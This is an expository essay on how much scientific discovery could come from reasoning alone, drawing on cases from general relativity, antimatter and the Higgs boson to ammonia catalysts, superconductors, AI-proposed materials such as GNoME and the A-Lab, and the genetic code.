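Einstein did not derive the equations of general relativity from data about Mercury, but he had been checking his theories against the planet's orbit since 1913, and a poor match helped persuade him that he needed a new theory. Shalyt and colleagues are therefore about half right when they write that he did not build general relativity from the Mercury data, and that he began with abstract principles and looked for evidence afterwards.

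The abstract principles were also less reliable guides than they are reputed to be. Einstein hoped that a body's inertia would come entirely from the other matter in the universe, but in the finished theory it does not. He thought that general covariance made all motion relative, but in 1917 the physicist Erich Kretschmann objected that a clever enough theorist can write almost any theory in arbitrary coordinates. Norton argues that more ordinary requirements, especially the conservation of energy and momentum, did more to keep Einstein from going wrong. In 1912, Einstein weakened the principle of equivalence because it conflicted with conservation.

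Einstein's starting point for general relativity included three centuries of observations of falling bodies, the experiments behind special relativity and some very careful astronomy. The popular picture of the theory as a work of pure thought owes a lot to Einstein himself, who said later in life that only a formal mathematical principle could have led to its equations. Janssen and Renn call such statements highly misleading, and think he made them mainly to justify the mathematical approach he was then taking to a unified theory. Giacomini (2026), in *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902*, notes that Einstein often described theoretical physics as an essentially solitary activity, with little visible dependence on other people's texts. An AI given only the texts available in 1911, a test some researchers have proposed, would also have those observations and experimental results to work from.

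*The Coherence Principle* (Jimenez, Peña Garay and colleagues, 2026) estimates how plausible general relativity would have looked in advance. It multiplies a theory's prior weight by about 0.37 for each well-tested rule the theory breaks without good reason. General relativity breaks four of the rules that physicists accepted in 1900, so it gets about 2% of the weight of a theory that breaks none. By the rules of 1915, which included special relativity, Newton's gravity breaks at least two and general relativity none, so the odds favor general relativity by about seven to one. Jimenez and colleagues admit that hindsight may have influenced the exercise, and the exact numbers mean little. Still, it is plausible that a brilliant reasoner in 1900 would have rejected the right theory for what were then good reasons.

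The first new test came in 1919, when British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that their light bent by about 1.75 arcseconds, as the finished theory predicts. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists did not detect them until 2015.

### Antimatter and the missing energy

In 1928 the British physicist Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that combined quantum mechanics with special relativity. It gave the right values for the electron's spin and magnetism, which physicists had previously had to put in by hand to match experiments. It also had solutions with negative energy. In relativity, energy E, momentum p and mass m obey

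E² = p²c² + m²c⁴

and a square root can be positive or negative. An older kind of physicist could have thrown the negative answers away, but in quantum mechanics an ordinary electron ought to be able to drop into those states. Dirac proposed that other electrons already fill them all. If one were missing, the hole would behave like a particle with a positive charge.

Dirac took the holes for protons, the only positive particles then known. But a proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, and Hermann Weyl showed that a hole must have exactly the electron's mass. Robert Oppenheimer added that if the holes were protons, electrons would fall into them and ordinary atoms would destroy themselves almost at once. In 1931 Dirac accepted this and predicted a new particle. Carl Anderson photographed its track the following year while studying cosmic rays in California, though he was not looking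 for it. Other theorists had been able to correct Dirac's error without a new experiment because it conflicted with known facts. Le Verrier had no such conflict to show him that Vulcan didn't exist.

In 1930, physicists again had to choose between giving up a law and proposing an unseen object. In beta decay, a kind of radioactive decay, some of the energy seemed to vanish. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up exact conservation of energy. Wolfgang Pauli kept the law and proposed that an undetected particle was carrying the energy away, much as Le Verrier had proposed an unseen planet. Pauli was right, although nobody detected the particle, the neutrino, until 1956.

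In the 1950s, most physicists accepted the rule that the laws of nature do not distinguish left from right. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested this for the weak force, which causes beta decay. A reasoning system could find such a gap in the published record, but filling it took an experiment on radioactive cobalt. Chien-Shiung Wu's team showed in 1957 that the weak force breaks the rule completely. Jimenez and colleagues estimate that in modern particle physics and cosmology, 20% to 40% of settled cases have favored the proposal that broke an accepted rule.

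### The Higgs boson and supersymmetry

By the early 1960s physicists knew that the weak force has a very short range, which suggested that the particles carrying it were heavy. But the most promising mathematics for describing forces seemed to require carriers with no mass. In 1964 Higgs, Englert and several others showed that if a certain field has a non-zero value even in empty space, the carriers can gain mass from it while the underlying equations keep their symmetry. Higgs pointed out that the field should have its own particle.

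Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam built this idea into a theory of the weak force later in the decade. In 1983 experimenters at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, found the heavy carriers close to their predicted masses. But the theory did not fix the mass of the Higgs particle, so experimenters had to search a wide range with one accelerator after another. In July 2012 two teams at the Large Hadron Collider announced that they had found it, with a mass about 133 times that of a proton.

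The mass of the Higgs particle was itself a puzzle, because calculations suggested that quantum effects should make the particle enormously heavier unless something cancelled them. Supersymmetry, a theory from the 1970s, provides the cancellation by giving every known particle a partner. Among its other attractions, it offers a candidate for the unseen dark matter in galaxies. But the cancellation only works neatly if the partners are not too heavy, so many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to produce them. After more than a decade of collisions, experimenters have not found any. In the simplest versions of the theory, they have ruled out a partner for the gluon, which carries the strong nuclear force, up to roughly 2,000 times the mass of a proton.

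These results do not refute supersymmetry, because the theory does not fix the masses of the partners and theorists can always suppose that they are too heavy to have been found. Einstein could not have adjusted his figure of 43 arcseconds in that way. The reasons for believing in the Higgs mechanism and in supersymmetry also differed. The Higgs mechanism resolved a definite conflict between a theory and the known behaviour of the weak force, while the case for finding supersymmetry at this collider depended largely on "naturalness", the expectation that the numbers in a theory should not have to balance each other with extreme precision. Jimenez and colleagues describe naturalness as poorly defined and count the Higgs mass among its known counterexamples.

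### What the successes have in common

The successful predictions involved few variables. Le Verrier needed one mass and one orbit to describe Neptune. Einstein's formula for Mercury uses the Sun's mass, the size and shape of the orbit and two constants of nature. With so few variables, a theorist could calculate a number and check whether it was right.

These advances also depended on other people's very precise measurements, usually made for another purpose. If astronomers' errors for Mercury had been ten times larger, they would have found no discrepancy to explain. Einstein told Sommerfeld that the result had given him a new appreciation of astronomy's "pedantic precision", which he used to make fun of in private.

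The laws of physics also hold everywhere, so a reasoner who finds one can make a huge number of predictions from a small amount of data. Because all electrons are identical, an equation that describes one describes them all. Maxwell could use Weber and Kohlrausch's measurements of charge, made in a room in Germany, to draw conclusions about starlight.

These three advantages don't guarantee success, since the case for Vulcan had all of them. Most of the theorists who succeeded also had a conflict to resolve between two things that physicists had good reason to believe. Newton's gravity conflicted with special relativity, and massless force carriers conflicted with the short range of the weak force. A reasoning system could find conflicts like these without a laboratory, and could probably resolve some of them.

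The time from prediction to test depended much more on equipment than on the quality of the reasoning. Galle already had a telescope and a chart, and found Neptune in one night. Finding the Higgs boson took 48 years and a 27-kilometre ring of magnets. The theory of the Higgs field did not explain how to build that ring, and Maxwell's equations did not explain how to make the good spark Hertz needed. All of these predictions were about things that already existed in nature, and designing a substance or a machine that has never existed is a different task.

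Physicists have also benefited from being able to ignore most details. Le Verrier, for example, could treat a planet as a point. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that physics has compact laws partly because what happens at one scale of size or energy often has little effect on others, which let people discover the laws one scale at a time. They add that the scales often do not separate as neatly for electrons in ordinary matter, and that much of chemistry and biology has the same problem.

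## How far can chemistry and materials science be calculated instead of tested?

In 1929 Dirac wrote that physicists completely knew the laws behind "the whole of chemistry", but that the equations were far too complicated to solve exactly. He called for practical approximations, and physicists and chemists began developing them almost at once, as the physicist Andrew Zangwill describes. Researchers can now calculate some properties of some substances more accurately than anyone can measure them, but for others the calculations are still too unreliable to replace even a crude test.

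### Why the equations are so hard to solve

Chemical bonds depend on electrons, and electrons obey an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. Its solution is a wavefunction, which gives a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. Because electrons repel each other, where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are, so nobody can solve for them one at a time.

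To store a wavefunction on a computer, a chemist can divide space into a grid with K points in each of its three dimensions. One electron can be at any of K³ points. A second electron can also be at any of K³ points, wherever the first one is, so two electrons have K³ × K³ = K⁶ arrangements. For N electrons the number is

K³ᴺ

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Storing their wavefunction on a very coarse grid, with 10 points per dimension, takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Each extra electron multiplies the amount of storage needed by 1,000, so a computer with a million times as much memory could handle only two more electrons.

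In *Electronic structure of matter*, the physicist Walter Kohn (1999) uses the term "exponential wall" for the way wavefunctions become exponentially harder to calculate as the number of electrons grows. He estimates that even a rough wavefunction for 100 electrons would need about 10¹⁵⁰ adjustable numbers. Very small molecules need far fewer and can be calculated accurately. For example, breaking a hydrogen molecule, which has two electrons, takes 4.75 electronvolts (eV, a unit of energy suited to single electrons). The first quantum calculation, in 1927, gave 3.14 eV. By 1933, a calculation with 13 adjustable numbers gave 4.70 eV, and modern calculations have smaller errors than the experiments.

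Although the figure of 10⁸⁴ rules out calculating the whole wavefunction by brute force, chemists can still get good answers. They usually need only an energy or the shape of a molecule, and Kohn points out that these depend on far fewer variables. Even a wavefunction that is badly wrong as a whole can give an accurate energy.

### Density functional theory and GW

The most popular approximation, density functional theory (DFT), avoids computing the joint wavefunction of all the electrons. In 1964 Kohn and Pierre Hohenberg proved that the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space, is enough to determine the lowest energy a substance can have. On the 10-point grid, storing the density takes 1,000 numbers whether there are 28 electrons or 28,000.

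Kohn and Lu Sham published a practical procedure the following year. They replaced the real electrons with imaginary ones that do not interact with each other but move in a shared field, which is chosen to give them the same density as the real electrons. A program guesses a density, calculates the field and solves a separate, easy equation for each imaginary electron. Together, the solutions give a new density, and the program repeats the process until the density stops changing.

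This would be exact if physicists knew the formula for the part of the energy that covers the subtler ways electrons avoid each other. Instead, they use approximations. The simplest, the local density approximation (LDA), treats each small region as if it were part of a uniform gas of electrons. Later versions also account for how quickly the density changes from place to place. Probably no exact formula could be computed quickly for every system. In 2009 Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that such a formula would also solve problems that computer scientists believe are hard even for quantum computers. But their proof concerns the worst cases, and ordinary molecules may be much easier.

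One test of these approximations is the band gap, a range of energies that no electron in a pure crystal can have. It helps determine the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. LDA often gives a gap half the true size or less. It gives silicon about half its true gap and predicts that germanium, a semiconductor, is a metal.

A more expensive method, GW, calculates the energy needed to add or remove an electron, allowing for the way the other electrons rearrange themselves around it. (G and W are the two main quantities in its equation.) In their standard forms, the cost of LDA grows with the cube of the number of electrons and the cost of GW with the fourth power. Suppose a large computer takes one minute to run LDA for 100 electrons. If the methods differed only in how their costs grow, the times would be roughly these:

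| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Programmers have since found versions of both methods whose costs grow more slowly, but large systems remain expensive.

GW's extra computation makes it much more accurate. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde and two colleagues tested a thorough version of it on a range of crystals. Its band gaps were very close for some, but off by about 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. In 2025 Max Großmann and colleagues compared several versions on a much larger set of materials. The thorough version gave gaps about 15% too large on average. When they added a correction for the attraction between electrons and the holes they leave behind, the results were accurate enough to identify measurements that were probably wrong.

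For a pure, orderly crystal, the best calculations now compete with experiments. A real lump of silicon is harder to calculate because its properties depend on its temperature and impurities, and even a perfect solution of Schrödinger's equation would not reveal what the lump contains.

### What machine learning has changed

Most machine-learning methods in this field make DFT faster instead of more accurate. A neural network trained on a large set of DFT calculations predicts the energy of a new arrangement of atoms directly, often thousands of times faster than DFT, but it also reproduces DFT's errors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes one such training set, OMol25, which contains more than 100 million DFT calculations on structures of up to 350 atoms, covering 83 elements.

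Other researchers have used machine learning to better approximate the unknown formula itself. In 2025 a Microsoft team introduced Skala, a neural network trained to do this using much more accurate calculations for small molecules. On a standard test of the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, its average error was about 0.04 eV, close to chemical accuracy. All the training data came from computers, so a reasoning system could make this kind of improvement without a laboratory. Extending it to large molecules and solids will be harder, because the computing time for the reference method that chemists usually trust most grows with the seventh power of the size of the system. Doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the computing time by 128.

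Chemists need this much accuracy because the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier it has to cross. The rate is roughly proportional to

e^(−E/kT)

where E is the height of the barrier, T is the temperature and k is a constant. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 eV in the barrier makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about 50. An error of 0.04 eV makes it wrong by a factor of about five. Errors of 0.1 eV or more are common in DFT, although they partly cancel when a chemist compares two similar catalysts.

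### How chemists found the ammonia catalyst

The chemists who developed industrial ammonia production had none of these methods, but they had some useful theory. One nitrogen molecule and three hydrogen molecules make two molecules of ammonia. Since four molecules become two, high pressure should favour ammonia, and Fritz Haber's experiments in Karlsruhe confirmed that it does. Chemists can use this kind of theory to calculate how much ammonia a mixture can eventually produce, but not to work out how to make the reaction fast enough to be worth running.

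In 1909 Haber made ammonia in a small high-pressure apparatus, with the metal osmium as the catalyst. The chemical company BASF assigned Carl Bosch to make the process industrial. Bosch (1932) explains in *The development of the chemical high pressure method* that osmium vaporised on contact with air and that the world's supply was only a few kilograms. A later estimate is 80 kilograms, which was still far too little. Haber's other good catalyst, uranium, was extremely sensitive to oxygen and water.

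Alwin Mittasch led the search for a replacement by screening, which means testing many candidates to find the few that work. According to the International Fertilizer Association (2023), Mittasch's team covered nearly every element in the periodic table and had tested more than 2,500 formulas in 6,500 runs by 1910. They used small reactors with removable cartridges that held about two grams of catalyst. Bosch reports that 24 test reactors ran day and night for years, eventually completing 20,000 tests.

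In November 1909 the team tried a piece of magnetite, an iron ore, from a particular place in Sweden. It gave exceptionally good yields, although other samples of magnetite had failed completely. Mittasch concluded that impurities were responsible, and the team began adding small amounts of other substances to iron. They settled on a catalyst of iron with oxides of aluminium and potassium, and later versions also contain calcium.

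In earlier work for BASF, Mittasch had learned that metals form compounds with nitrogen more readily when certain stable oxides are present. The biographical entry *Mittasch, Alwin* says that he expected the catalyst to form such a compound briefly, and that this expectation guided his search. BASF also guessed in a 1910 patent, broadly correctly, that the added oxides form a fine skeleton that keeps the metal's surface from deteriorating. Reasoning suggested a kind of mixture, but BASF needed tests to find which mixture worked and how long it lasted.

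The published record was less useful for designing the reactor. Bosch's team first tried a small production reactor in 1910, and its two steel tubes each burst after 80 hours. The team initially suspected nitrogen, because the literature described a brittle compound of iron and nitrogen, but chemical analysis found no nitrogen in the damaged steel. Under a microscope, they saw that hydrogen had got into the metal and removed the carbon that made it strong. Bosch solved the problem with a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong outer wall, which had holes to let the leaking hydrogen escape. The first plant opened in September 1913, as BASF's *Fertilizer out of thin air* recounts.

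### How long it took to explain the catalyst

Gerhard Ertl notes in *Reactions at Surfaces* (2007) that almost all ammonia plants still used this type of catalyst nearly a century later. For most of that time, chemists did not understand how it worked. In 1974, after 50 years of experiments, Paul Emmett, a leading researcher on the subject, could say that the slowest step was nitrogen attaching to the iron, but not whether the nitrogen then reacted as molecules or as separate atoms.

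Ertl settled the question by studying clean, flat iron crystals in a vacuum, which were much simpler than the industrial catalyst. As he raised the pressure of hydrogen, the number of nitrogen atoms on the surface fell sharply. According to Physics Today's *Nobel chemistry prize honors career in surface science*, he concluded that the hydrogen was reacting with these atoms, and in 1983 he published a diagram of the energy at every step. Only about one in a million of the nitrogen molecules that hit the iron split and stick. Potassium makes splitting easier, and aluminium oxide stops the tiny iron particles from fusing together. By combining the measured rates of all the steps, chemists could calculate the output of real ammonia plants quite accurately.

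Even then, nobody had watched the surface while it was making ammonia, because the instruments did not work at high enough pressures. Stockholm University's *The Reaction Mechanism for Catalytic Ammonia Production Experimentally Determined* (2024) describes the first experiment to do so. The team found that the iron stays metallic instead of turning into a nitrogen compound and that, as theorists had predicted, a different step becomes the slowest at lower temperatures. The experiment still ran at pressures far below those in a factory.

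The full industrial catalyst is even more complicated. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports that its working form appears only during activation. The iron becomes porous, potassium spreads over its surface, and the other oxides form cement-like materials that hold the structure together. A calculation based on the solid that goes into the reactor would therefore miss the changes that produce the working catalyst.

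A modern chemist could probably have skipped a good many of Mittasch's 20,000 tests. DFT can estimate how strongly each metal binds nitrogen. A good catalyst must bind nitrogen strongly enough to split the molecule but weakly enough to release the ammonia, and iron, ruthenium and osmium rank near the top on this measure. In 2001 Claus Jacobsen and colleagues in Denmark used the same reasoning to explain why a mixture of cobalt, which binds nitrogen too weakly, and molybdenum, which binds it too strongly, makes a very active catalyst.

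Reaction rates are harder to predict. In 2005 Karoliina Honkala and colleagues calculated how fast a ruthenium catalyst would make ammonia, and came within a factor of 3 to 20 of the measured rate. This was impressive for a calculation that started from quantum mechanics, but they also needed microscope measurements of the catalyst's particles. An engineer would also want to know how much activity a catalyst keeps after several years, which Mittasch's team learned about theirs by leaving their reactors running.

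### Two kinds of superconductor

Theorists can calculate the properties of one family of superconductors quite well, but mostly not those of another. Physicists have understood the first family since 1957, when John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how vibrations of the atoms can bind electrons into pairs. For a long time, this explanation did little to help anyone find materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. In early 1986 the record was 23 kelvin, or 23 degrees above absolute zero.

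In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zürich, found signs of superconductivity above 30 kelvin in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper. Müller was looking at oxides like this one because he thought distortions around certain atoms might bind electrons unusually strongly. But he had no theory that could predict which compound would work or at what temperature. Within months other physicists had replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 kelvin, which is warm enough to use cheap liquid nitrogen for cooling. By 1993 a copper oxide containing mercury had reached about 134 kelvin at ordinary pressure.

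Physicists had still not agreed on why the copper oxides superconduct by the mid-2020s. Electrons in these materials repel each other so strongly that the usual approximations fail. LDA, for example, wrongly predicts that pure lanthanum copper oxide, an insulator, is a metal. In 2022 a team led by Séamus Davis measured how the density of electron pairs varies from place to place in one copper oxide. The results matched a theory in which magnetic interactions between neighbouring copper atoms bind the pairs. In 2024 another team calculated that a much simplified model of electrons hopping around a grid does superconduct under roughly the right conditions. Neither result lets a chemist calculate the temperature at which a new copper oxide would superconduct.

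With hydrogen compounds, the calculation came first. Hydrogen atoms are light and vibrate quickly, so the 1957 theory suggests that they could bind electron pairs at high temperatures if enough pressure turned the compound into a metal. In 2014 Yinwei Li, Yanming Ma and colleagues used DFT to predict that hydrogen sulfide would superconduct at about 80 kelvin under 1.6 million atmospheres. Later that year Defang Duan and colleagues predicted 191 to 204 kelvin for a related compound with more hydrogen. Mikhail Eremets's team in Germany tested the first prediction by squeezing hydrogen sulfide between two diamonds, and in 2015 reported superconductivity at 203 kelvin. The pressure had turned their sample into the compound that Duan's team had studied.

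Later predictions also succeeded. In 2017 theorists predicted superconductivity at around 280 kelvin in a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen, and within two years experimenters had measured it at 250 to 260 kelvin. In 2025 Ma's group reported superconductivity at 298 kelvin, about room temperature, in a predicted compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen. All these materials need well over a million atmospheres of pressure, so nobody can make a useful wire from them. Theorists are now looking for compounds that work at ordinary pressure.

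Theorists had the 1957 theory for decades before they made predictions like these, because they also needed fast computers, good approximations and programs that could search for likely crystal structures. Sometimes nobody thought to do the calculation. Chemists had known magnesium diboride since the 1950s, and laboratories could buy it, but nobody noticed until 2001 that it superconducts at 39 kelvin. The 1957 theory explains this well. A reasoning system that worked through lists of known compounds could plausibly find other cases like it.

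Calculations can also raise false hopes. In July 2023 researchers in South Korea claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducts above room temperature. Within days, a DFT calculation suggested that some of its electrons have a narrow range of energies, a feature found in some superconductors, and many people took this as support. When other laboratories made the material, they found that pure crystals were insulators and that a copper sulfide impurity explained the sudden drop in resistance the Korean team had reported. The calculation may have been right about the idealised crystal it described, but it could not show what was in the Korean samples.

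### How many computer-proposed materials work?

The best evidence that chemists can predict new solids comes from small, well-understood families of compounds. In 2015 Romain Gautier and colleagues examined a family of 483 possible three-element compounds, of which chemists had made only 83. They calculated that 54 of the other 400 should be stable. They made 15 of these, and all 15 had the predicted crystal structure. Chemists already knew many close relatives of these compounds, which made the task easier than predicting a completely new type of material.

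In 2023 Google DeepMind applied the same idea on a much larger scale with GNoME. A neural network estimated which candidate crystals would be stable, DFT calculations checked the promising ones, and the results were used to train the network further. A crystal counts as stable here if no combination of competing substances with the same elements has a lower energy. GNoME produced 2.2 million candidate structures, and about 380,000 of them passed the strictest version of this test.

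Other laboratories had made 736 of the structures without relying on GNoME's predictions, which is good evidence that GNoME can recognise a real crystal. But 736 out of 380,000 is not a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the rest. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found little sign of compounds that were new, believable and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical.

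At the same time as the GNoME paper, a group in Berkeley, California, reported on the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that tries to make inorganic powders without human help. The group originally reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds that calculations had suggested would be stable. This would have strongly validated the calculations if the compounds had all been new.

The chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software that identified each product from the way it scattered X-rays had often done so poorly. The predictions were also flawed, because DFT calculations usually give each element its own fixed places in the crystal, while in many real solids two similar elements share the same places at random. Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues thought that about two-thirds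 of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration of what an automated laboratory could do. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab paper was later corrected.

A similar dispute followed Microsoft's MatterGen, a program that generates crystal structures with properties a user asks for. Microsoft's partners in Shenzhen made one of the generated materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen designed to resist compression. Its measured stiffness was within 20% of the target, a respectable result. But the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that it appeared to be a disordered compound first made in 1972, and that the program's training data included it. MatterGen helped the researchers choose a material with roughly the right stiffness, but the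 material was probably not new.

Calculation has been more clearly useful for narrowing down a long list. In 2024 Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported using machine learning and physical simulation to reduce about 32 million possible battery materials to 18. Chemists made one of the leading candidates, which replaces part of the lithium with sodium, and used it in a small working battery. The calculations greatly reduced the number of physical tests, but the chemists still had to test whether the material conducted well enough.

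There is no reliable count of how many computer-proposed materials have been made and work. Stanford HAI describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries across science as short, and says that AI can propose far more than scientists have the resources to test. Because so many proposals go untested, the short list is weak evidence that they are bad. A system that checked its predictions for disorder and searched the older literature properly could avoid some of the mistakes made over the A-Lab and MatterGen without new experiments.

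It would have more trouble working out how to make the materials. A stability calculation compares finished substances, but a chemist has to choose the starting powders, temperature and heating time, and the mixture may form a different substance partway and react no further. Scientific American reports that researchers usually know what went into the furnace and what came out, but not the reactions in between. The A-Lab is installing a furnace that can follow those reactions as they happen, because the data needed to predict them do not yet exist.

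## Why has biology depended so heavily on experiment?

Chemists know the equations that govern their substances, even when they can't solve them. Biologists have the same equations, but they also need to know what evolution happened to produce, which isn't in the equations. For example, several brilliant theorists tried to work out the genetic code by reasoning before anyone could read it by experiment.

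Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Each is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and their order largely determines what the protein does. Genes store that order in DNA as a sequence of four chemical units called bases. To make a protein, a cell copies the gene into RNA, a similar molecule whose bases biologists write as A, C, G and U. Sequences of these four letters therefore have to specify 20 amino acids. Pairs of letters give only 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, which is too few for 20 amino acids, while triplets give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which seems like far more than needed.

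### The code without commas

Triplets raise another problem, because nothing in the sequence marks where one ends and the next begins. A cell could read GACCUGCUA as GAC, CUG, CUA, but if it started one letter late, it would read ACC, UGC and so on, and make a different protein.

In *Comma-less Codes*, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) proposed a code that needs no marks to separate one triplet from the next. They published a version of the idea in a journal the following year. They supposed that only some triplets stand for amino acids, and that when two of these are side by side, the triplets that overlap both are meaningless. A cell that starts reading in the wrong place would then find no triplet it could use. They then asked how many meaningful triplets such a code could have.

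The four triplets that repeat one letter have to go. If AAA meant something, two copies of its amino acid in a row would give AAAAAA, and a cell could find AAA in the wrong place. The other 60 triplets fall into groups of three that are rotations of each other, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. If ACG has a meaning, then ACGACG must be a possible message. But that message also contains CGA and GAC, so neither can have a meaning. At most one triplet in each group survives, and the maximum is

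(64 − 4) / 3 = 20

A code with all 20 is possible. One such code takes the letters in the order A, C, G, U and allows a triplet only if its middle letter comes later than its first and its last letter comes no later than its middle. That gives two triplets with C in the middle, six with G and 12 with U. A reader who starts one letter late gets a triplet that begins with the middle and last letters of an allowed one. The code doesn't allow this triplet, because its middle letter comes no later than its first. A reader who starts two letters late gets a triplet that ends with the first two letters of an allowed one. The code doesn't allow this triplet either, because its last letter comes later than its middle.

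This argument produced exactly the right number, 20, without assuming it. Crick's colleague Sydney Brenner later told Goldstein (2018), in *On Francis Crick, the genetic code, and a clever kid*, that 20 became "the magic number", and that people assumed any theory that produced it must have some truth in it.

They should perhaps have been more suspicious, because an incompatible theory had already produced the same number. In 1953 the physicist George Gamow suggested that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped hollows in DNA, of which there were 20 kinds. Fry (2022), in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, describes how Crick argued against this theory using published data. In Gamow's scheme neighbouring code words shared letters, so only some amino acids could sit next to each other. Fred Sanger had just worked out the order of the amino acids in a few proteins, and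 Crick concluded from these sequences that the code words probably did not overlap.

Crick and his co-authors were cautious about their theory. They began their note with Francis Bacon's warning that the subtlety of nature far exceeds the subtlety of argument, and ended it by saying that in any case the idea "makes a nice problem". Crick later wrote that the theory might be "complete nonsense" or "the heart of the matter".

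### What the experiment found

In May 1961 Heinrich Matthaei, working with Marshall Nirenberg at the US National Institutes of Health, ran the experiment that ended the theory. They ground up bacteria and destroyed their DNA with an enzyme, which left an extract that could still make protein (Nirenberg and Matthaei, 1961, *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli*). They then added artificial RNA containing only the letter U and a radioactive form of the amino acid phenylalanine. If the extract built phenylalanine into a protein, the protein would be radioactive.

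They measured 44 radioactive counts per minute for each milligram of protein without the artificial U-only RNA, and 39,800 with it. RNA made only of A gave 50, and RNA made only of C gave 38. The U-only RNA had little or no effect on seventeen other amino acids. The product also behaved like a pure chain of phenylalanine, which is unusually hard to dissolve.

In the comma-free code UUU has no meaning, so RNA made only of U should produce no protein. Nirenberg and Matthaei had not shown that the code words were three letters long, but this did not help the theory, because a comma-free code rules out words that repeat a single letter, whatever their length. Before their paper went to press, they added that RNA made only of C led to a protein containing the amino acid proline, so CCC, a second forbidden triplet, also had a meaning.

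In the real code, 61 of the 64 triplets stand for amino acids, most of which have several triplets each, and the other three mark the end of a protein. In effect, the cell finds a starting signal and then reads three letters at a time. Crick and his co-authors had considered a rule of this kind, in which the cell fills positions in order from one end, but they had no evidence for or against it, so they set it aside and worked on the more interesting alternative. Crick had also raised the possibility that several triplets could share a meaning, in *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis* (1955). So the theorists had thought of both features they needed, but they found no reason in the published record to prefer the duller theory to the elegant one.

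### Reading the rest of the code

Crick and Brenner expected decoding the remaining triplets to take about a year, but it took until 1966, mainly because it was hard to make RNA with a chosen sequence, as ChemistryViews recounts. At first biochemists could only join letters at random. In a mixture of 75% U and 25% G, about 42% of the triplets should be UUU, and each arrangement of two Us and a G should make up about 14%. Nirenberg compared these percentages with the amounts of each amino acid in the resulting protein. He could then tell that leucine, cysteine and valine each had a triplet with two Us and one G, but not what order the letters were in.

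The chemist Gobind Khorana found a way to make RNA with a repeating pattern. The sequence ACACAC contains only the triplets ACA and CAC, wherever the cell starts reading, and it produced a protein in which threonine and histidine alternated. One triplet therefore codes for threonine and the other for histidine. The sequence AACAAC can be read as all AAC, all ACA or all CAA, and it produced three proteins, each made of a single amino acid. One was made of threonine. ACA is the only triplet in both sequences, so it codes for threonine and CAC codes for histidine.

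Anyone can follow this reasoning in a minute once they have the results. Faster reasoning would have shortened the five years very little, unless it had also led to an easier way to make RNA.

### A prediction that came true

Crick's 1955 note also contained one of the few detailed predictions in molecular biology that turned out to be right. Gamow had assumed that amino acids fit directly against DNA. Crick could see nothing on DNA's surface that would distinguish valine from the very similar leucine and isoleucine, but DNA does have a pattern of places where hydrogen bonds can form. He therefore proposed that each amino acid first attaches to a small adaptor molecule, probably made of RNA, which recognises the right place on the template by its hydrogen bonds. He predicted about 20 kinds of adaptor, and 20 enzymes to attach the amino acids to them.

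The adaptors exist, and biologists now call them transfer RNA. Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik discovered them at Harvard at about the same time, by breaking up rat liver cells and finding out which parts are needed to make protein. They had not heard of Crick's idea, and he did not know about their work until early 1957. Even then he did not immediately recognize their molecule as his adaptor, because it was bigger than he had expected.

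Fry shows that Crick's prediction of adaptors had little effect on other scientists. James Watson wrote to Crick that he disliked the idea, and biochemists at a London meeting objected that they would already have found the 20 enzymes it required if they existed. The experimental discovery of transfer RNA persuaded people almost at once. Crick's theory was right, but biologists would probably have learned about transfer RNA at much the same time without it.

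The adaptor hypothesis and the comma-free code came from the same person in the same period, but only the adaptor hypothesis proved correct. It followed from a physical difficulty that any living cell had to overcome. The comma-free code relied on a guess that cells had evolved a neat way to avoid misreading, when a less neat way was available.

### Two models of DNA

Crick had already succeeded with theoretical modelling in 1953, when he and Watson worked out the double helix by building models, but they had an unusual amount of help from other people's data.

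Rosalind Franklin, at King's College London, had found that DNA has a dry form and a wet form, and had taken much clearer X-ray pictures of the wet form than anyone before her. She also had evidence that the molecule's backbone was on the outside. According to the National Library of Medicine, Crick realised that the symmetry she had measured in DNA crystals pointed to two chains running in opposite directions, an inference she and her colleagues had missed. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found that DNA contains roughly equal amounts of adenine and thymine, and of guanine and cytosine. The chemist Jerry Donohue told Watson and Crick that they had been using the wrong shapes for two of the bases. With the right shapes, adenine paired naturally with thymine and guanine with cytosine, and both pairs had the same width.

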